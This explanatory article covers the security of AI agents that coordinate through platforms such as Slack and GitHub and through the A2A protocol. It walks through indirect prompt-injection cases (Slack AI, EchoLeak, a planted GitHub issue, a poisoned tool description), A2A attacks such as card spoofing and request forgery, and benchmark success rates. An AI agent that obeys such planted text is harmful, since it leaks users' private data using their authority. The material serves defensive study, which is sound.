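# Security risks of AI agents that communicate through platform APIs

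## How AI agents use shared platforms

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions in other programs, such as editing a file, opening a ticket or posting a message. Companies have begun to connect agents to the platforms their staff already use. A platform is any shared service that many accounts read and write, such as the chat system Slack, the code host GitHub or a software package registry. Two agents communicate through a platform when one changes something on it and the other reads the change and acts on it, even if nobody set up a protocol for this.

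The security risks of agents communicating through platform APIs depend mostly on who wrote a piece of text, on whose authority, and what the agent reading it has permission to do. The technology involved is ordinary, since an agent runs on a fairly simple loop and reaches a platform with the same kind of web request that other software has used for years.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files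 in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which a user types one sentence asking the model to fix the failing tests in a particular file. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then makes calls to read two files, edit one of them and rerun the tests, which now pass. Its last reply is a short text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Apart from the user's sentence, everything added to the prompt during the run comes from the model's replies, the test program and the files.

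The harness can also block tool calls. In Anthropic's kit, the developer can list tools that run without approval and tools that never run. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The prompt keeps growing during a run. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same design for the Copilot command-line agent, in which each pass through the loop is one call to the model and each call includes the whole history of messages, tool calls and results. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As a run approaches that limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation.

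### Instructions and retrieved content are both text

In Codex, the prompt starts as a list of items. Each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). OpenAI documents five roles for its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Before the model can process the list, though, software has to flatten it. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the code to run them, documents this step for its Transformers library. A template combines the messages into one formatted sequence, with special markers that show who each message is from. The markers differ from model to model, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs drastically worse. The software then converts the sequence into integers, each standing for a piece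 of text in the model's vocabulary. Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but from here on, "token" means a string that a platform accepts as proof of permission.

Everything an agent retrieves goes into the same prompt. A log line, a web page or a colleague's chat message is added as the result of a tool call. Codex labels it as tool output. Anthropic's kit uses the same message type for tool results and for anything the user adds while the loop is running.

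Developers train models to respect the labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level and the model is supposed to favour the higher level in a conflict. No separate mechanism guarantees that the model will do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Without that boundary, a model may treat text from an unauthorised source as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

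### What a platform checks before it accepts a request

Agents usually reach a platform through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the platform accepts from software. GitHub's *Getting started with the REST API* describes the parts of a request. The method states the type of action, such as GET to retrieve something or POST to create something, and the path identifies the thing to act on. Headers carry details such as the name of the calling program, and parameters hold the content. Most requests that change anything also need an access token. For example, a program opens an issue (GitHub's term for a ticket) by sending a POST request to the path for that repository's issues, with a title and optional body text.

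Posting a chat message works similarly. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the request needs a token, a channel identifier and, in the simplest case, the text. If Slack accepts the request, the response contains a copy of the message and a timestamp that other requests can use to refer to it, for example to reply to it. An app can generally post about one message per second to a given channel. An agent posts a message with one tool call, in which the model's output supplies the channel and the text, and the surrounding software can attach the token.

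*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for granting programs limited access to accounts, introduces tokens as a replacement for users giving outside programs their passwords. A program with the password had far more access than it needed, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other program too. Under OAuth, the user approves a request for access and a server issues a token, a string that represents particular permissions for a particular period. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. The service presents its token, and the site checks that it is valid before sending the photos.

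A token's scopes are the operations it allows. According to Slack's *Scopes*, an app starts with no access and can do only what its scopes permit. For example, the `chat:write` scope lets it post messages. A scope can limit what a token does but cannot give the token's owner new permissions, as GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* states.

A token also determines whose account an app acts through. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes the two kinds that Slack apps mostly use. With a bot token, an app acts as itself. Its messages appear under its own name, and it receives events from the channels someone has added it to. With a user token, the app acts as a particular employee. Its messages appear under that person's name, it can read the channels that person can read, and Slack treats each action as if the person had performed it. Ussery, an engineer at Slack, recommends bot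 tokens for most purposes, partly because an app that relies on someone's user token breaks when that person's account closes.

The platform decides whether to accept a message based on the account, the token, the scope and some local rules. Slack lists several dozen errors that can stop a message. For example, the token may be invalid, expired or revoked, or it may lack the necessary scope. The user may not be a member of the channel, or the channel may be read-only. The message may be too long, or the app may be posting too fast. None of these errors depends on what the message asks its reader to do. The request also does not have to state why the agent sent it or which part of its prompt led to the call.

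### The 2 a.m. incident

The Coalition for Secure AI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) uses a story about a software outage to show these parts working together. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, brings together AI and security specialists from industry.

At two in the morning, an outage triggers an alert that starts a dormant on-call agent before any human has noticed the problem. Within seconds, the agent pulls logs, scans monitoring dashboards and reads internal documentation. It opens a new Slack channel, joins it, and looks up who is on call. The current shift includes both human engineers and specialised agents.

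The on-call agent uses the logs to trace the outage to a code change from a few hours earlier. It cannot repair code itself, but the company has a remediation agent with permission to draft patches during incidents. The on-call agent posts a message to it in the channel: "Can you write the code change that would solve this problem for me?" The remediation agent reviews the problem and posts a fix. The two agents then thank each other.

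The agents in this exchange communicate through the channel, with no special connection between them. Both monitor it for mentions and other events. The on-call agent names the remediation agent in a message, which triggers a notification. The remediation agent reads the message and its context, works on the problem and posts its answer. A second notification prompts the on-call agent to read the channel again. The on-call agent sends the request as the content of a tool call, and the remediation agent receives it as part of its prompt.

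Meanwhile, the on-call agent has posted another request, asking a search agent to look through the company's internal material for the most recent owner of the faulty code and the best people to contact. The search agent finds them and adds them to the channel.

The human engineer on duty checks their phone ten minutes after the page. By then the channel contains a diagnosis, and there is a pull request on the code host, which is a proposed code change that does not take effect until someone merges it. The engineer scrolls through the agents' conversation, reviews the code, then approves and deploys it.

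The story depends on each agent having different access. The coalition describes the permissions partly in a list and partly in its commentary on each phase, and together they come to roughly this:

| Agent | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| On-call agent | Alerts, production logs and dashboards, without customers' personal data; internal documentation; the on-call schedule | New chat channels and chat messages |
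| Remediation agent | The code repository; requests in the channel | Code in its own sandbox; pull requests, which it cannot merge; chat messages |
| Search agent | Shared documents, chats and transcripts of all-hands meetings across the company | Chat messages; new members of the incident channel |

Only the human may approve the change and put it into production. The Coalition for Secure AI correctly describes the on-call agent's access to production data as read-only, but the agent can write to the chat system. Everything the other two agents do in the story begins with something it wrote there.

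The paper is inconsistent about which agent submits the pull request. One diagram shows the on-call agent submitting it, but another diagram and the list of permissions assign that step to the remediation agent. The second version fits the rest of the design better, because submitting pull requests requires some write access to the code host, and the on-call agent otherwise has none.

The paper labels the scenario a composite, although its opening line places the alert inside the infrastructure of a member of the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition's summary for a wider audience, *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026), also calls it a composite of how some technically advanced companies work. The coalition states that some of the companies furthest ahead in adopting AI already operate this way and that the practice is spreading. It also describes "virtual employees", agents on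 Slack that write documents, search internal knowledge bases, bring in the right people and hand tasks to other agents with different permissions.

The paper does not name these companies or estimate how many there are, so it is better evidence that the arrangement exists than of how common it is. It gives a plausible reason for companies to want the arrangement. Agents that work in the same channels as staff can use the company's existing identities, permissions and audit records, and people can read the conversation as it happens.

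## Communicating through a platform versus negotiating directly

In the outage story, the on-call agent asked for a code fix by posting in a channel that the remediation agent was monitoring. It could instead have sent the request directly to the remediation agent, using a protocol for proposing, accepting and refusing tasks. The remediation agent might receive the same sentence either way, but the route affects how much it can find out about that sentence before acting on it.

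In platform-mediated communication, one agent acts on a change that another made to a platform. The agent that made the change does not have to intend this, or even know that the other agent exists. Explicit negotiation is defined much more narrowly, as a direct exchange in which identified agents propose, accept or refuse a task under an agreed protocol. Two agents can exchange messages directly without negotiating, for example if neither can check who the other is.

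### The Contract Net protocol

Negotiation between programs is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of processors, or nodes, that solve a problem together because none has enough information to solve it alone. Smith proposed that nodes with tasks find suitable idle nodes by negotiating contracts. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) defines a contract as an explicit agreement between the node that generates a task (the manager) and a node willing to carry it out (the contractor).

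Smith's main example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. One negotiation goes like this:

1. Node 25 has processing power but no sensors. It broadcasts a task announcement that describes the task, restricts bidding to nodes with sensors in a certain area, lists the details a bid should include and sets a deadline.
2. The sensor nodes rank the announcements they receive by their distance from each manager. Just before the deadline, node 42 sends node 25 a bid with its position and a list of its three sensors.
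3. Node 25 compares the bids, looking for good coverage of its area and a mix of sensor types. It sends node 42 an award that names two sensors to use.
4. Node 42 does the work and reports the results. Node 25 can also end the contract early with a termination message.

A bid is binding in Smith's version, so node 42 cannot turn down the award. But a manager that already knows which node it wants can skip the bidding and send that node a directed award. The node then accepts or refuses, and a refusal includes a reason, such as ineligibility.

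Every message has fixed slots, which the nodes fill in using a simple common language. A node decides whether to bid by running procedures that a programmer wrote for that type of task. Telling a node in English to ignore its eligibility rules would have no effect, because the node can't interpret English.

Smith did not design the Contract Net to withstand attackers. He assumed that the nodes cooperate, and even let them send each other procedures to run. The benefits he claimed were speed, reliability, easy extension and a good fit with problems spread over a wide area.

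### The Agent2Agent protocol

The best-known current protocol for negotiation between AI agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other, so an agent that delegates work, called the client, does not see the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

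In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each agent publishes an Agent Card so that clients can discover it. The card is a file that describes the agent's identity and skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A client can fetch the card from a standard address on the agent's web domain, look it up in a catalogue or get it from its own configuration.

The protocol has stricter requirements for identifying the client than for identifying the receiving agent. The client obtains credentials outside the protocol and attaches them to every request, and the receiving agent must authenticate each request. The client "should" check the other server's certificate, and the card "may" carry a digital signature. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and "may" makes a feature optional.

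The client proposes work by sending a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The receiving agent either answers directly or creates a task with its own identifier. There is no separate message for acceptance, so an agent in effect accepts a task by starting on it, which changes the task's state to "working". Refusal has its own state, "rejected", which Google Cloud's developer reference page *REST Resource* defines as the agent deciding not to perform the task, either at the start or after finding that it cannot or will not continue. An agent can also pause a task to ask for more input or for authorisation.

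A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The specification requires an error if a client sends another message to a finished task. *Life of a Task*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that any follow-up has to begin a new interaction.

A2A involves less negotiation than the Contract Net. The client chooses an agent, largely from its card, and sends it a request, without announcing the task to a group or collecting bids. This is most like one of Smith's directed awards. Some agents do negotiate first. An earlier version of the same page, A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, describes agents that use messages to settle what they can do and how much work a task involves before creating the task. These messages can be in ordinary prose.

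### Stigmergy and tuple spaces

One older model of platform-mediated communication comes from biology. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for the way termites coordinate when they build a nest. A termite drops a pellet of soil, and the growing heap prompts other termites to add to it, without any termite instructing another. More generally, stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium.

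In computing, the classic example is Linda, which David Gelernter introduced in 1985 and developed with Nicholas Carriero. Linda is a set of operations for coordinating programs through a tuple space, a shared store of short records called tuples. The operation `out` adds a tuple, `rd` reads a tuple that matches a given pattern, and `in` reads a matching tuple and removes it. If no tuple matches, the program waits. For example, one program might add a tuple containing the word "resize" and an image number, and any program that resizes images could then take it.

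A program can write a tuple without naming itself or the reader, and the tuple stays in the tuple space after the program stops. Gelernter and Carriero saw this as a strength, because programmers could add or replace programs without changing the others. Smith made the opposite assumption, that "No memory is shared by the nodes".

A platform such as Slack or GitHub resembles a tuple space with user accounts. It usually records which account made each change and restricts who can read its contents, but people and outside organisations may be able to write to it too. A Linda program takes values out of a tuple and runs code that a programmer has already written, whereas an agent adds the text it reads to its prompt, and its model's output determines what it does next.

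*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of agent security, compares several ways for agents to communicate. In one, which it calls environment-mediated communication, agents write to a shared environment that collects and distributes their messages. The main risk is that one agent's malicious entry can reach every agent that reads the environment, possibly all at once. The survey's example, AgentVerse, is a framework for systems that a single developer controls. A company's chat system has many more writers, so the risk there is probably greater.

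Wibowo and Polyzos also see risks in direct messages. They warn that a compromised agent can persuade other agents in conversation, and that instructions can be hidden in parts of a structured message that filters do not check. Their comparison usefully lists possible failures but does not measure how often each occurs.

### What the receiver learns

The table compares a typical change on a platform with a request under A2A.

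| | Change on a platform | Request under A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The account that made the change, on most platforms | The client whose credentials came with the request |
| Purpose | Only what the text itself indicates | A new request or a message about an existing task; the details are often free text |
| Authority | The account had permission to write there | The client has permission to call this agent; the agent's own rules cover everything else |
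| Intended reader | Sometimes clear from a mention or an assignment | The agent at the address the client called |
| End of the exchange | Usually none; the text stays until someone changes or deletes it | One of four final states |

Nothing in either column of the authority row shows the receiver whether the sender's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted this particular action. The A2A specification requires each agent to check authorisation on every request but leaves the rules to the agent's developer.

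Slack and GitHub check credentials before they accept a change, much as A2A does before an agent accepts a request, so the difference in identifying senders is also smaller than it first appears. A2A's clearer advantages are in the last two rows.

### Hard cases

A chat message that names another agent has several features of negotiation. When the on-call agent mentioned the remediation agent in the incident channel, the message came from a known account, had an intended reader and an obvious purpose, and got a reply. It was still platform-mediated, because the agents had no agreed procedure for accepting, refusing or finishing the task. Any other agent in the channel could also have read the message and acted on it.

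Two agents could run something like the Contract Net in a chat channel if both used agreed message forms and checked each other's accounts. They would then be negotiating directly, and the platform would only carry their messages. If a third agent read an award in the channel and started work on it, the same message would be platform-mediated for that agent, which took no part in the negotiation. Whether a message counts as direct negotiation or platform-mediated communication therefore depends on who reads it as well as on the message.

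Some systems let a manager agent call a worker agent as a tool. The manager's request becomes the arguments of a function call, and the worker's answer is the return value. Wibowo and Polyzos class both this and communication through a shared environment as indirect. They point out that a security monitor that scans only chat logs will miss instructions inside the arguments.

Under the definitions here, a manager agent's call to a worker agent is neither platform-mediated nor a negotiation. The manager addresses a particular worker, and the exchange ends when the worker answers, but nothing passes through a shared platform, and the worker may have no defined way to refuse. If the worker also saves notes to a shared repository and another agent later acts on them, those notes are platform-mediated communication.

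A comment on a shared document may be meant for one colleague but also reach an agent that someone has asked to summarise the document. If another agent wrote the comment and the summarising agent acts on it, this counts as communication between agents. It doesn't count if a person wrote the comment, but the summarising agent still has to decide whether to follow it.

Log lines are the hardest case to classify because software writes most of them automatically, and an agent whose request triggers one may not know that the log exists. If an agent chooses a file name, a server records the name in an error message, and an on-call agent acts on that message, the two agents have communicated through the platform, because the first changed something on a shared service and the second acted on the change.

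This definition excludes text that no agent reads and text that an agent reads without acting on it, though one could object that it still covers almost everything an agent does. It fits the security problem better than a definition based on intent would, because an attacker can use any path from writer to reader, whatever its designers intended. However, it also means that a company cannot list all of its agents' channels by looking only at the ones it set up for communication.

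### The argument for negotiating directly

The table suggests an argument that agents would be safer if they negotiated directly:

1. The receiver knows who is making a request, because the protocol authenticates the caller.
2. The receiver knows that a message is a request meant for it, so it does not have to look for instructions in text written for other readers.
3. The receiver can refuse before it does any work.
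4. The exchange ends, so old messages cannot set off new actions.
5. Someone who can only leave text on a platform therefore cannot get an agent to start a task.

Each of the first four premises is partly true of A2A, but they all have the same weakness. The content of a negotiated message usually ends up in a model's prompt, and the model may follow instructions in it no matter how the message arrived.

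The first premise holds for the agent that makes the call, but not for whoever wrote the message it carries. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which a user's request included the address of a resource inside another agent's private systems. A host agent, which passes users' requests to specialised agents, forwarded the request. The specialised agent fetched the resource and sent its contents back to the user. Authenticating the host would not have prevented this, because the host had sent the request.

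A model may read an outsider's text before any request is made. *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), from the network-testing company Keysight, describes a demonstration in which a host agent put the full text of other agents' cards into the prompt it used to choose an agent for a job. One card contained adversarial text, and the model treated that text as authoritative input to its plan. *a2a samples*, the A2A project's own collection of demonstration code, warns developers to treat cards, messages, results and even status reports from outside agents as untrusted input.

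An agent's ability to refuse requests protects it less when a model makes the decision. A Contract Net node used a fixed procedure to check whether it was eligible for a task. An A2A agent can also use a fixed procedure, but if its developer leaves the decision to a model, the model has to read the request to judge it, and the request may contain text meant to influence that judgement.

The fourth premise is true of tasks but not of conversations. A finished A2A task cannot restart, but a new task can share its context identifier (a label that groups related tasks and messages) and inherit context from the earlier exchange, so text from the old task may still influence the new one. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has named an attack "agent session smuggling" and describes it as specific to communication in which agents keep track of a session.

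### How often attacks on A2A succeed

Li and colleagues also measured how well A2A systems resist attack. They built a test system from the project's official samples, with a host and three remote agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. They tried six attacks. Five of them succeeded in every trial:

- In capability cloaking, an agent has abilities that its card does not mention.
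- Half-open task flooding leaves many tasks waiting for input until the system runs out of capacity.
- Cycle overflow gets agents to pass work around in circles.
- Agent-side request forgery is the case described above, in which an agent fetches a private resource.
- Artifact-triggered script injection returns a result containing code that could run in the user's browser.

The sixth attack, card spoofing, succeeded about 82% of the time on average across five models. In each trial, the model had to identify one genuine card among ten imitations. A random pick would be wrong about 91% of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance.

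These figures are better evidence that A2A does not supply these protections by itself than of how often a well-defended system would fail. The samples are meant to demonstrate the protocol, and they come with a warning that developers should add protection before using them in production. The test also counted cloaking as successful whenever the system did not detect the hidden abilities, which is almost certain if nothing checks for them. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

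Li and colleagues then added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filtering tool, between the user and the host. It cut the success rate of request forgery to between 23% and 48%, depending on the field, and the success rate of circular work to between 66% and 73%. Task flooding still succeeded at least 85% of the time, and script injection at least 91%. Request forgery was easiest to catch because the internal addresses follow recognisable patterns. Flooding is harder to spot from the text because each message may look like an ordinary incomplete request, and the harm comes from their number.

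### What a protocol can protect

Ordinary software can enforce much of what A2A adds without relying on a model's judgement. It can reject callers without valid credentials, refuse messages to finished tasks and hide each client's tasks from the others. It can also limit how many unfinished tasks a client may have. The protocol does not set this limit itself, but Li and colleagues recommend it as one defence against flooding.

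Signed cards would help with spoofing, because a client could check a signature instead of asking a model which card looks genuine. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare stresses that a signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since someone signed it with a particular key. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. A valid signature also doesn't protect against adversarial text that the card's owner put there, or show that the agent behaves as the card describes.

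A2A also lets an agent that needs a credential or a human's approval pause its task in a state called "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent. Ghumare notes that entering this state does not authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential it received during one pause covers later messages. The protocol's preferred way to send credentials is by a separate secure route, since every agent in a chain could read a credential sent with the messages. The mechanism works only if the agent recognises that an action needs approval.

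The protocol cannot determine whether a properly delivered request reflects what the sender's principal wants, or stop a model from obeying text inside a message it has accepted. It also does not control what an agent reads while carrying out a task. If the remediation agent accepted requests only through A2A, a stranger's chat message could no longer start a repair. But to write the repair, the agent would still have to read the repository, including anything other agents and outside contributors had left there.

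## Prompt injection through content stored on a platform

Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public GitHub repository, and anyone who knows an employee's address can email them. An agent that later reads the issue or email is open to indirect prompt injection, in which the unauthorised instruction arrives in content the agent retrieves. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model the instruction as a user.

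### How stored text becomes a command

The sequence usually has four steps:

1. Someone with permission to write on the platform posts text there.
2. An agent fetches the text, perhaps weeks later, while doing something harmless for its user, such as summarising new issues.
3. The harness adds the text to the prompt as the output of a tool.
4. The model treats part of the text as an instruction and replies with a tool call, which the harness runs with the agent's own token.

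The failure happens inside the model, and every request passes the platform's checks because the attacker is allowed to post, the agent is allowed to read the post, and the agent's token authorizes the final action.

An agent that ignored every instruction in the content it retrieves would be less useful, because much of the useful content on a platform consists of instructions. Bug reports list steps for reproducing the bug, tickets are requests for work, and the remediation agent in the outage story did its job by acting on a request in a channel. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that disregards such statements to avoid paying a fraudster will also disregard genuine approvals.

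### Injection as a bypass of authorisation

Early research on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker with no direct contact with the model could place instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve. They tested this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat feature, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. The retrieved text could change what an application did, including whether and how it called other APIs.

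Recent accounts focus less on the wording of an attack and more on authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as instructions in external content influencing an agent even though their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes injection as a way around authorisation. A user who asks an agent to read an email has not authorised it to follow instructions in the email. If the agent follows them anyway, the attacker has in effect started an action that the agent carries out with the user's authority. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions to do something that its requester had no permission to do.

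The harm from an injected prompt depends mainly on what the agent can do when it reads the text, and much less on how clever the text is. Suppose a stranger leaves the same malicious comment for two agents. One can only read public code and answer its user, so the worst result is a misleading answer. The other also holds a token for private repositories and can post in public, so the comment could cause it to leak private code.

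Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where each piece of content came from. A platform belongs in both records because an agent needs permission to use it and reads untrusted text from it. An ordinary API check uses only the record of authority.

Developers train models to rank sources, and current models ignore most injected instructions, so the review overstates the problem when it describes models as treating all text in their context as equally authoritative. Its argument about authority still holds, because it requires only that models sometimes obey injected instructions. The review rightly criticizes existing tests, which mostly count how often a model obeys injected text and do not consider what an obeyed instruction could access or affect.

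### Disclosed cases

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor described a prompt injection flaw in Slack AI, a feature that answers questions using a workspace's messages. Any member of the workspace could plant instructions for Slack AI by posting them in a public channel. Slack AI could search everything that the person asking could read, including private channels. PromptArmor showed that the planted instructions could make Slack AI give an answer containing a link that would send a secret from a private channel to the attacker if the user clicked on it. Slack deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

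EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email, documents and chats. An attacker did not need an account at the company and could simply email the injected text to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email alongside internal material, and that material could then leave the company without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. It reported that the flaw had not affected any customers.

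In May 2025, Invariant Labs published a demonstration of an attack through a GitHub issue. The agent was connected to GitHub by a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to a model. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue in the user's public repository, and the agent's token also gave it access to the user's private repositories. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read one that the researchers had planted, collected private information, including the names of private projects and the user's salary, and published it in a pull request on the public repository.

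Invariant found no bug in the server's code that GitHub could patch. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional "lockdown mode", in which the server withholds content in public repositories unless its author has permission to change the code there. Slack and Microsoft could change their products for everyone because each ran the whole service. In the GitHub case, no single company controlled the server, agent and broad token that the user had combined.

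Tool descriptions can carry instructions too. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts another demonstration by Invariant, from April 2025, in which a malicious tool server ran alongside a legitimate one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's operator wrote a tool description that led the agent to misuse the WhatsApp tool and send the user's message history to a stranger. Approval prompts did not help because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

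In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant started certain built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

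Unlike in the earlier cases, ordinary software misidentified who was giving the command in the Chrome flaw, so even a model that resisted every injected sentence would still have run the task.

Two other reports from that month concern control over the agents themselves. In *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents. In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes researchers who needed only one edit permission to create malicious agents on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent there could take over every other agent in the same project.

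### How well current models resist

System cards are reports developers publish about a model's safety and abilities. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI released in early September 2026 both include a test that grew out of a public contest. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

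Each of the 41 scenarios gave the attacker control of one piece of content, such as an email or the description of a pull request. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so successful attacks did not become harder to find.

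Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange, since contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. That information does favor the attacker, but the rates also average over contestants of very different skill, so a skilled attacker with the same information would probably succeed more often.

Gray Swan then collected successful attacks into a benchmark, choosing ones that tended to work on several models. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

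| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They are roughly comparable, but the sets of attacks (1,804 and 1,810) and the safeguards differ slightly. In Anthropic's test, for example, a filter for cybersecurity and biology topics sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Most models from other companies in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

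In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests count failures differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI generates its internal attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the model may be better prepared for those attacks than for others.

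TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

One of OpenAI's tests closely resembles communication between agents through a platform. An agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board, where existing messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

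### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark of fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. As an extra safeguard, the probes in the table inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

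| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

These rates are far above the 0.1% per attempt that the same model scored on the fixed benchmark. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

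All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests answered by the older fallback model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but a filter determined which requests it answered, and those attacks may have been easier to resist. Users also get the whole system, so the fallback model's failures still affect them.

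Attacks succeeded less often outside coding. When agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. However, the testers had developed these attacks against an earlier model and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

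### Why a low failure rate can still matter

Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for the quality of text but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

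1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 1.5% in 15 attempts, 9.5% in a hundred, and 63% in a thousand. A thousand attempts is not many on a platform, because the attacker can post many times, and a single post can count as many attempts if different agents read it or the same agent rereads it on another day.

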